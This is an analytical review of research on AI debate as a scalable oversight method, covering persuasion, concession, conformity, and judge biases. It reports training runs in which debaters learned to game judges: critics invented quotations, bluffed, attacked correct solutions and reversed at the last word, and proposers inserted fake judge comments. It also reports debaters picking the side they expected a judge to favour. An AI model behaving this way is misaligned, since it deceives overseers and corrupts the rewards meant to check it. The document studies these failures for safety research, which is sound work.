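Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first measured what the models thought of the motions, which the confidence experiment did not do. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording, and treated that answer as the model's prior belief. They admit that this is a fairly weak test of belief.

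Each model then chose which side to defend. The researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own answer. For example, a model that put professional duty ahead of retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own answers much more often after reading such a description than when they knew nothing about the judge. These descriptions were fictional, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective.

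The models were told their goal was to convince the judge, so changing sides was a reasonable way to follow instructions. But it weakens the hope that debaters who choose their own answers will pick the true one, because these models often chose the answer they expected the judge to already favor. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, but GPT-4o and o3 did so more often in debate.

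Carro and colleagues also had every pair of models debate each question from both sides. They rated the debaters on an Elo scale, which estimates strength from wins and losses. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A less encouraging explanation is that the debaters and the judge may have shared most of their opinions, so a model defending its own belief would usually have been defending the judge's belief too. It would then win more often even if sincerity contributed nothing. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which models were arguing. Many of the questions were also ones on which most AI assistants would agree, such as whether a student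 should look up answers during an online exam. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure the judge's beliefs beforehand, which Carro and colleagues suggest for future work.

Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Models were also slightly more aggressive when arguing against their beliefs. The researchers point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they aren't sure this applies to models. A simpler explanation may be that models offer more evidence when they have a harder case to make.

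Whatever the cause, a well-supported argument doesn't show that the model believes it. This is useful when a model plays devil's advocate, since these models avoided the half-hearted arguments that Stevens and Cohen worried about. But it also means that a judge can't detect an insincere debater by looking for such arguments.

### Rules against conceding

Carro and colleagues told the debaters at every turn that they could not concede or abandon their stance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses almost the same rule, that debaters are "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". It adds an "argumentation requirement" that each debater reason from a general belief that fits its side and never assume the opposite, even if that conflicts with what it knows.

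On the topic of supersonic passenger aircraft, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market, and the false one is that the policy focused on exploratory research. Without the argumentation requirement, a debater defending the false statement could admit that the aircraft were flying and argue that the policy was "exploratory" in some loose sense. The two debaters would be saying nearly the same thing. The researchers feared this because developers have trained the models to be truthful. They cite this concern to justify the argumentation requirement, not the ban on conceding, but the ban also keeps the two positions distinct.

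Both rules make sense for testing whether a judge can recognise a falsehood. But they prevent researchers from learning from the transcripts how readily the model would have conceded the question, or whether debaters with the wrong answer would have conceded more often than debaters with the right one. That comparison would distinguish willingness to concede from a general tendency to give in. Researchers could still look for concessions on smaller points, which the rules allow.

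The confidence study didn't forbid conceding, but its debaters read in advance that dropped arguments and shifts of position would count against them. The template for the closing speech asked them to explain "why any losses don't undermine case", so they could admit losing a point only while arguing that it didn't matter. The judges' instructions were milder than what the debaters had read. Judges had to consider how strong a dropped argument had been and whether leaving it unanswered had weakened the case.

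The same templates make fair representation hard to observe, because they required a debater to quote the exact claim it was rebutting. The rule is good for debate, since a critic who must quote the claim about three consecutive numbers will find it harder to drop the word "consecutive". But accurate quotation under this rule doesn't show whether the model would have quoted accurately without it.

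In *Arguing for the Truth?*, a course project with looser rules, Mester had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from two standard tests, assigning each debater one of two answers. In the mathematics and physics debates, where the prompts cast the models as experts, debaters repeatedly abandoned their assigned answers. Some admitted their mistake and proposed working out the correct answer with their opponent. Claude told the human evaluator that it knew it was supposed to maintain its position but, as a mathematician, had to acknowledge an argument that was definitely wrong.

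Some of these concessions look like the virtue that the other studies prevented, but others don't. Mester describes debates in which both debaters changed their assigned answers, sometimes to ones that weren't among the options. One of the two had started with the correct answer, so at least some debaters presumably gave up a position they should have kept. Mester doesn't count how often any of this happened, and the models are old. Mester also worries that a model could pretend to be honest if it knows humans are evaluating it. Mester later co-authored both studies that forbid conceding.

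### Giving way in cooperative discussion

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a cooperative procedure with no winner. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over a few rounds. The majority answer usually becomes the group's final answer. The procedure shows how readily models change their answers when they have no side to defend and face no penalty for conceding.

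Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models. They told each model to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. They compared each group's majority vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. All ten groups became less accurate on common-sense questions, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On a test of general knowledge, seven groups became less accurate, and one fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics problems, six groups improved. Wynn and colleagues report that models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and that they tended to agree with flawed reasoning instead of challenging it.

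Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied cases in which the agents disagreed and at least one of them was right. They counted a "disagreement collapse" whenever the group did not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. The table gives the range of collapse rates across combinations of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B in discussions without a judge.

| Group size | General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
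|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 55–63% | 80–86% |
| Three agents | 27–37% | 43–52% |

These figures combine the Concessionaire's failing with the Deaf Dogmatist's, so they are not simply rates of caving in. When one of two agents is right and the other is wrong, the disagreement counts as collapsed if the right agent gives in or if the wrong agent refuses to. Accuracy scores suggest that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right often nearly cancelled out. Two copies of Qwen scored 66.6% on MMLU Pro after discussion, compared with 66.5% for a single copy working alone. A mixed pair scored 81.0% on CommonsenseQA, below the 85.5% that the better of its two models scored alone.

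*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a clearer measure of how often models give way, using panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, the minority judges' rate rose to 53.8%. The requirement added no evidence about the question, so better reasons can't explain all the extra changes.

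Some changes of answer have little to do with the other agents. A model may simply give a different answer when asked again, or it may be influenced by an alternative in its prompt regardless of who suggested it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) makes the second point about tests of peer pressure, as its title indicates. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) also separates conformity from other reasons for changing a stance. Rates like 25.1% are therefore best read as upper limits on how often a model gives in to social pressure.

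*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this agreeableness largely to training with human feedback, which it says penalises confrontation and dissent. It also finds that discussion can harm reasoning in other ways, and that the damage depends on the model. In the paper, models that corrected their own work alone did better than similar models that debated without guidance.

A model can also agree outwardly without fully giving up its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activity of agents that yield to a majority and finds that they still represent the premise they started from. This is another reason not to treat a change of answer as proof of open-mindedness. It doesn't prove that the agents still believe their old answer, since a person who has honestly changed their mind can also remember what they used to think.

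There is also a mathematical reason why being influenced by others is not enough. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) builds on a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for each answer and adds its peers' answers to it. Suppose an agent has three votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and adds the vote of a peer who is right 60% of the time. On average, it will then have 3.6 out of 6 votes for the right answer, which is 60%, the same share as before. An agent that only counts votes is easily influenced but not open-minded, and it can expect to improve only if it also examines the reasons and can tell good ones from bad ones.

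### How much the prompt decides

When researchers assign an untrained model a side and tell it to win, it behaves more like the Deaf Dogmatist. It defends its side to the end and grows more confident as the debate goes on, although "deaf" is too strong because it can describe the objections to its position. In cooperative discussion, models behave more like the Concessionaire. Claude Sonnet 4 has behaved like the Deaf Dogmatist as a debater told not to concede, and like the Concessionaire as a judge on a panel that had to agree, where it gave up its view more than half the time when it was in the minority.

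Without firm instructions, the models in these studies were probably closer to the Concessionaire. Researchers had to forbid conceding, and Mester's debaters abandoned their assigned answers even though they could lose the debate by doing so. This evidence is weak, however, because telling a model that it is a mathematician encourages it to put the truth first, and telling it to treat other answers as advice encourages it to revise its own.

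Yao and colleagues tested the prompt's influence directly with eight versions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. Groups without a judge did worst when every agent was highly agreeable and best when they combined troublemakers and peacemakers. So a few sentences in a prompt can largely determine whether a model resists or gives way. They seem to have less control over whether it does so at the right time, since a peacemaker also gives in to bad reasons and a debater forbidden to concede also resists good ones.

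If a virtue or vice must be a stable disposition, these models had neither when it came to conceding, because their behaviour changed too much with their instructions. Researchers who compare a trained debater told to win with an untrained assistant told to cooperate may therefore attribute stubbornness to the training reward when the prompt caused it. To avoid this, they would need to give both models the same prompts, including at least one that allows the debater to concede.

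## What AI debate judges reward

Training reinforces whatever wins the judge's verdict, so a debater's habits after training depend on what sways the judge as well as on how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge picks the honest debater 80% of the time if that debater admits its doubts and 85% of the time if it hides them. The judge is fairly accurate either way, but training on its verdicts would teach the honest debater to hide its doubts.

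To find out what a judge rewards, researchers have to change one feature of how a debater argues, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Most studies of debate judges measure only accuracy, and most experiments on style use single answers or pairs of answers instead of debates.

### Accuracy after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers both people and models as judges. The 507 human participants were not experts in the ten scientific and technological topics. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate on the statement. Among those in a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

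The debate percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. Part of the rise may be due to the low starting point, since judges who guessed again at random would be right half the time. The debater defending the truth would still have lost 42% of the time, so a single verdict is a noisy reward.

When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident judges were also more reliable. In a larger pool of human judges, 27.6% rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those judges were right. Developers could train debaters on confident verdicts alone, but that would increase the reward for making judges feel sure.

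The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows six that the researchers tested without giving them any beliefs about the topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

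Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how they would judge questions they couldn't answer alone.

### What the judge already believes

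The researchers also prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, then showed both groups the same debates. Afterwards, judges with the true belief picked the true statement 93.4% of the time, and judges with the false belief picked it 8.1% of the time. Both groups had moved slightly further towards the belief they started with. Whether the debater defending the truth won would therefore have depended mostly on the judge's starting belief.

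Some of this may be instruction-following, because the prompt asked judges to respond authentically from the assigned viewpoint, though it also allowed them to change their minds for strong reasons. Other models were easier to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given the false belief, went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

The debaters in this experiment didn't know what the judges believed, but a debater in training could learn it from its wins and losses and exploit it. Developers who train a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, may run into a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score outputs as people would. On questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

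Panels of judges don't necessarily solve this. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave way to the majority more often than one who alone held the wrong answer. In the same study's panels of seven, 16.5% of judges in a correct minority gave way, compared with 8.6% in an incorrect one. Judges in a correct minority were, if anything, more confident, but the difference in how often the two groups gave way was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for confidence.

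The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of judges in a correct minority gave way to the majority, compared with 27.8% in an incorrect minority. So false views aren't more persuasive in general. But a debater facing a panel of copies of one model may need to convince only a majority, because the other judges tend to adopt the majority's view during discussion, whether or not it is right.

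### Answers that merely look right

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied how a judge decides whether an answer is correct when it has no answer key. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to produce more of the kind it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the model had become better at writing wrong answers that its judge accepted.

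Other judges accepted many of these answers too. Judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Zhou explains how far such a judge can overestimate a model. Suppose a share *a* of the model's answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of the right ones. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the model's true accuracy by (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*, which is at most 1 − *a*. With 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and the gap reached about 74.

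Telling the judge to recompute the answer, and to reject the one it was shown if uncertain, helped little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. A judge that works independently and accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The 71.9% rate shows that the answer it was shown influenced whatever recomputation it did.

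The remedy of committing to an answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem, so it works best where debate is least needed. In Zhou's coding tests, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Commitment can also entrench an error. The judges with false beliefs about technology had to choose a statement before they read the debate, and most of them stuck with their choice.

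Zhou describes the setting as closer to consultancy than to debate, where an opponent could point out the mistake. But an opponent doesn't always prevent this kind of error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares 20 combinations of models and formats, some with a critic and some without. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judge's errors were accepting a wrong answer from the proposer rather than rejecting a right one. That share depends partly on how often the proposers were wrong.

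### Manipulative presentation

The most direct evidence on how people respond to debaters' conduct comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The researchers had models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. For each story, they wrote an ordinary debate and 16 altered versions in which one side tried to exploit a bias in the judge. Some versions relied on first impressions, and others on extra length, jargon or fallacious reasoning. The other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

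The alterations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study can't show which kinds work.

The researchers kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and changed none in the other direction. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. They may be a better guide to what a trained debater would do, because training also selects for attempts that succeed.

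The alterations helped whichever side used them, whether or not it was right. If both debaters used them, the advantages might largely cancel out and leave the judges about as accurate as before. Training would still reward each debater for using them, because a debater that stopped would be at a disadvantage against an opponent that didn't. A developer who measured only the judges' accuracy could miss that training was rewarding the alterations.

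Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. But the researchers asked which side was manipulative after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

In the detective-story study, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the digit experiment, moving last was an advantage, so the best position may depend on the judge and the format. But each detective story had a fixed speaking order, and there were only four stories, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

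### Does admitting doubt cost votes?

Suppose the proposer in the divisibility debate says, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think 6 always divides n³ − n." Fein and colleagues added a hedge like this to answers and checked how the five reward models ranked them. A model that can answer the question should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, so they penalised doubt even where it was justified.

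*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in judges that were given a correct answer for comparison. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers as originally worded, but only 47.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges in the study judged answers by whether they were correct.

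Confident phrases didn't help in that test either. Llama-3-8B accepted 90.1% of the same answers when they contained phrases such as "I am confident that". Most of the judges accepted plain statements most often and hedged ones least often. A debater trained on such verdicts would learn to leave out its doubts, but not necessarily to sound emphatic.

More recent models haven't clearly lost this bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed high-confidence and low-confidence rewrites of scientific papers very differently, and neutral changes to the reviewing instructions didn't change this. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models rating job interviews scored hedged answers 2.6 on average and confident ones 3.3.

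A judge is sometimes right to give a hedged answer a lower score. If the judge can't check a claim, and speakers usually hedge when they are unsure, then a hedge is evidence that the claim may be wrong. A judge that has the correct answer can't justify the lower score this way. In a debate, the judge should also ask whether the opponent has good reason to be more confident. Models may find this hard. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that models discussing a problem changed their answers more often when the other model was more confident, though the confident model's arguments may also have been better.

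These experiments leave out the opponent, who could present a hedge as an admission of weakness or be caught overclaiming. Researchers could measure how honest doubt affects a debater's chance of winning by taking debates in which one claim is uncertain and varying only how strongly the debater states it. They would need some versions where the opponent challenges the overconfident statement and some where it doesn't. If hedging loses votes only when the opponent doesn't challenge overconfidence, cross-examination may be enough to protect an honest debater.

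Changing the judge instead may help. Fein and colleagues removed the component of the reward models' internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The models then penalised hedges less. They scored direct answers higher on questions whose answers they could rank correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. They did not become noticeably worse at other ranking tasks.

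### Length, tone and formatting

Earlier model judges often favoured longer answers, and developers have tried to correct this. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers, before and after a change in how they were presented. The order of the answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 21% and 37% for the two older judges.

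But all five newer judges turned against a better answer when the researchers padded it with unnecessary text, despite instructions to ignore length. Some of this may be sound judgment, because both answers in this test were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, an advantage that padding could reduce. However, Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise length too much, preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones.

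A length penalty could also discourage AI debaters from being fair, because a critic needs more words to quote the proposer's claim in full than to summarize it crudely. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges treat an accurate quotation as padding.

Emotional tone also changed the verdicts of typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing an explanation. The researchers ran the same tests on these models, rewriting answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. A typical model chose the better answer 99% of the time before it was rewritten and 42% of the time afterward. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. A debater trained on such verdicts would probably learn to write calmly, which would make it more pleasant to read but no less likely to misrepresent opposing arguments.

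These models' probabilities can also shift without changing the verdict. In response to invented citations, claims about majority opinion, changes of order or emotional tone, a typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 in about a fifth of cases. If developers use the judge's probability as the reward, as in the zero-sum game where a debater earns *p*, these shifts raise or lower the debater's reward even when the judge picks the same side.

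Model judges can also reward formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five model judges preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred them 57% of the time.

Developers often try to prevent these effects by instructing the judge. For example, one of the judge prompts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tells the judge to ignore persuasive language. Lukassen and colleagues' results on padding suggest that this may not be enough. The instruction also doesn't reward good conduct, because a judge that follows it perfectly gives fair and unfair debaters the same credit for the same answer.

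### Does conceding a point cost votes?

No study appears to have directly tested how model judges treat a debater that admits a mistake during a debate. The large study of human and model judges did not test this, because its prompt forbade debaters to concede. In the studies of entrepreneurs, people respected a speaker who backed down for a good reason, but that speaker had no opponent ready to exploit the admission.

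A suitable experiment could start from the moment when the critic points out that 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. Researchers would write several replies for the proposer, similar in length and tone:

- It admits that the rule was wrong and adds the missing condition.
- It adds the condition without mentioning the mistake.
- It claims to have meant the condition all along.
- It denies that 12 is a counterexample.

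The first three replies repair the proof equally well, so any difference between their win rates would come from how the judge treats the admission. If the second or third wins more often than the first, the judge rewards correcting mistakes but penalises admitting them.

The researchers would also need debates in which the critic's objection is unsound. Suppose the proposer wins 60% of the time when it concedes a sound objection and 50% when it denies one, but 45% when it concedes an unsound objection and 65% when it denies one. This judge rewards conceding only when the objection is sound. A judge that raised the proposer's win rate by 10 points for any concession would train a Concessionaire.

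Researchers should test concessions of the whole question separately, because a critic that makes one will probably lose. They could check whether the judge becomes more accurate when it treats the critic's remarks as testimony instead of as attempts to win.

### Does fair representation win votes?

The closest existing test of fair representation is the detective-story study, in which the altered speeches could contain any of seven fallacies, including the straw man. Together, the fallacies moved human verdicts by an estimated 7.1 points towards the side that used them, but the confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the result is compatible with either a substantial reward for fallacies or a small penalty. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the straw man, and the research on two-sided messages doesn't test fair representation.

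Some model judges have instructions that could help them notice a distortion. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* includes instructions to quote each side's exact words on every major point of disagreement and to look for fallacies. A judge that does this will quote the word "consecutive" even when the critic leaves it out, but it may not count the omission against the critic.

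To find out, researchers could give judges two versions of the critic's speech, with the same objections, that differ only in whether they restate the proposer's claim accurately. Some judges would see the proposer's original speech and others only the critic's account of it. In half the debates, the proposer would get a turn to correct any misstatement.

The results would show when a debater trained on these verdicts has a reason to be fair. If judges penalise the distortion on their own, even a critic with the last word does better by quoting accurately. If they penalise it only after the proposer complains, the critic needs to be fair only while the proposer can still answer. If the distorted version wins more votes even after a correction, training will teach the critic to misquote, no matter how often the judge picks the right answer.

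## What happened when models were trained to win debates

The most informative training runs so far are in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. DeepMind trained one model as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. The model's answers became more accurate, but as a critic it came to rarely admit that the proposer was right. DeepMind argues that this is acceptable because nobody will use the critic's output after training. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on whether habits a model learns in one role carry over to others.

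### Google DeepMind's runs

The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress, since developers would want to use debate on tasks where nobody has an answer key. Working alone, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

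A debate and the training that followed it went like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward is its share of the eight votes, and the critic's reward is one minus that share. If six votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
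5. The training algorithm uses both sets of rewards to adjust the one underlying model. About half of each batch trains it as a proposer and half as a critic.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model without a critic. In some runs the judge scored the solution by itself. In another, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on how well training with a fallible judge can work.

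| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a lone judge and training on true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, accuracy without a critic fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, so a developer with no answer key would not have known when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its best value and stayed there for much longer.

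### The critic stops conceding

The critic frequently conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did so by late training, as the payoffs for conceding predict. An honest critic should have conceded more often as the proposer improved. Once about three quarters of the answers were correct, a critic that could recognise a correct solution should have confirmed most of them.

The critic learned the same habits under two different prompts. The default prompt cast it as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of its role. The alternative prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic, if it found no mistake, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking instead of saying so. Under both prompts, the critic sometimes pointed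 out steps that the proposer had skipped and at other times quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they occasionally won a few, and the scoring rule rewarded even a few votes.

The researchers describe the critic's habits from a partly automated reading of transcripts and give no concession rate, so "rarely" could mean one debate in ten or one in a thousand. It is also unclear whether, late in training, the critic still conceded more often to correct solutions than to wrong ones, and whether its private reasoning accepted solutions that its critique rejected. Comparing the reasoning with the critique would help to separate lies from mistakes.

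Two published debates show how similar a good critique and a bad one can look. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out that a certain sum could not be below about 3.62, then assumed the sum could equal that bound. The critic correctly objected that it couldn't, because at that value an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one.

In the second, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that put three expressions in a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The critic attacked the way the proposer had ruled out x = 1. The proposer was right to rule it out, because the terms at x = 1 are 0, 1 and 2/3, and 0 multiplied by any ratio is still 0. The proposer's explanation was a little untidy, and the critic treated this as a fatal flaw, but the judge wasn't persuaded.

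In both critiques, the trained critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error". The phrase comes from the prompts, which told the critic to look for such an error if the proposer was wrong, but the trained critic dropped that condition. It did not misquote the proposer in either debate, but in the second it overstated how much its objection proved, which breaks one of the rules that Stevens took from Blair.

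### A weaker judge and a less honest critic

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic behaved much worse. The critic relied mainly on bluffs, routinely inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. It also added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When it did raise a valid objection, it was usually about a copying mistake.

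An invented quotation is a crude straw man, and the judge had the real solution to compare it with. The starting model and the reward rule were the same as before, so the weaker judge most likely caused the change. If so, any fairness the critic showed under the stronger judge depended on the judge's ability to check the critic's claims.

Giving the proposer a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate, and the proposer's accuracy rose nearly to its level in two-turn debates with the stronger judge. But the critic kept bluffing, even though its opponent could now expose it. One reason may be that the judge decided only whether the original answer was correct. If the answer was right, a critic caught inventing a quotation lost the debate, but it probably would have lost by conceding too, and it received no extra penalty for lying.

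The proposer's rebuttals also began to include bold type, capitals and accusations. In one debate, the critic only asked the judge to look closely at a derivative, without alleging an error. The proposer replied that the critic had misrepresented its argument and called the critique baseless. The reward isn't the only cause, because the rebuttal prompt told the proposer to try its hardest to argue against the critique.

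### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to cheat by filling its solutions with comments that it attributed to the judge or to an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

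In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But letter 9 may already be done, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct number is 704. The proposer also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that it expected an easy win. Bob was the name for the critic, but no critic took part, and the judge accepted the answer.

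Before the researchers added a real critic, the proposer had invented an opponent and had it concede. It stopped doing this once the critic was added, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Having an opponent therefore seems to have made the proposer more honest, while rewarding the critic for opposing made the critic less honest.

Another experiment separated the effect of the reward from the effect of instructions by telling the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first it tried to obey, though it sometimes mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same best accuracy as proposers with ordinary prompts. DeepMind's explanation is that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a false answer.

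Unlike the proposer, the critic did not become more honest with training. When the researchers told it to mislead a weakened judge, it invented arithmetical errors and kept doing so because the judge kept accepting them. The proposer told the truth despite an instruction to lie, and the "Honest Broker" critic went on the attack despite an instruction to be honest, because those behaviors were rewarded more. Neither change looks like a growing preference for honesty or dishonesty itself.

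### A critic that agrees and then attacks

DeepMind compares its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions from a standard set of competition math problems. Some of their runs used a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and others used the same Qwen model the debaters started from. In the shorter of two protocols, the judge decided after one solution and one critique. The longer protocol added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

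The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate produced better answers than training without a critic but worse ones than training on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. In the longer protocol, however, the weaker judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often for not being a complete proof, even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

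Answers improved even though the judge was rejecting correct ones, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that after a harsh critique, the judge accepts a correct solution 20% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. Both usually lose, but the correct one still earns more than the average attempt, so training makes correct solutions more common. The proposer can therefore improve even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones.

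In the longer protocol, the critic also learned to change sides. It would say in its opening critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare the solution wrong in its final statement, which nobody could answer. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of having the last word. The early agreement may also have helped, because it gave the proposer no objection to rebut.

This critic granted the whole question and then took it back, whereas a dishonest debater might be expected to grant only small points to gain trust. Counting phrases of agreement to measure willingness to concede would give the critic a high score despite the reversal.

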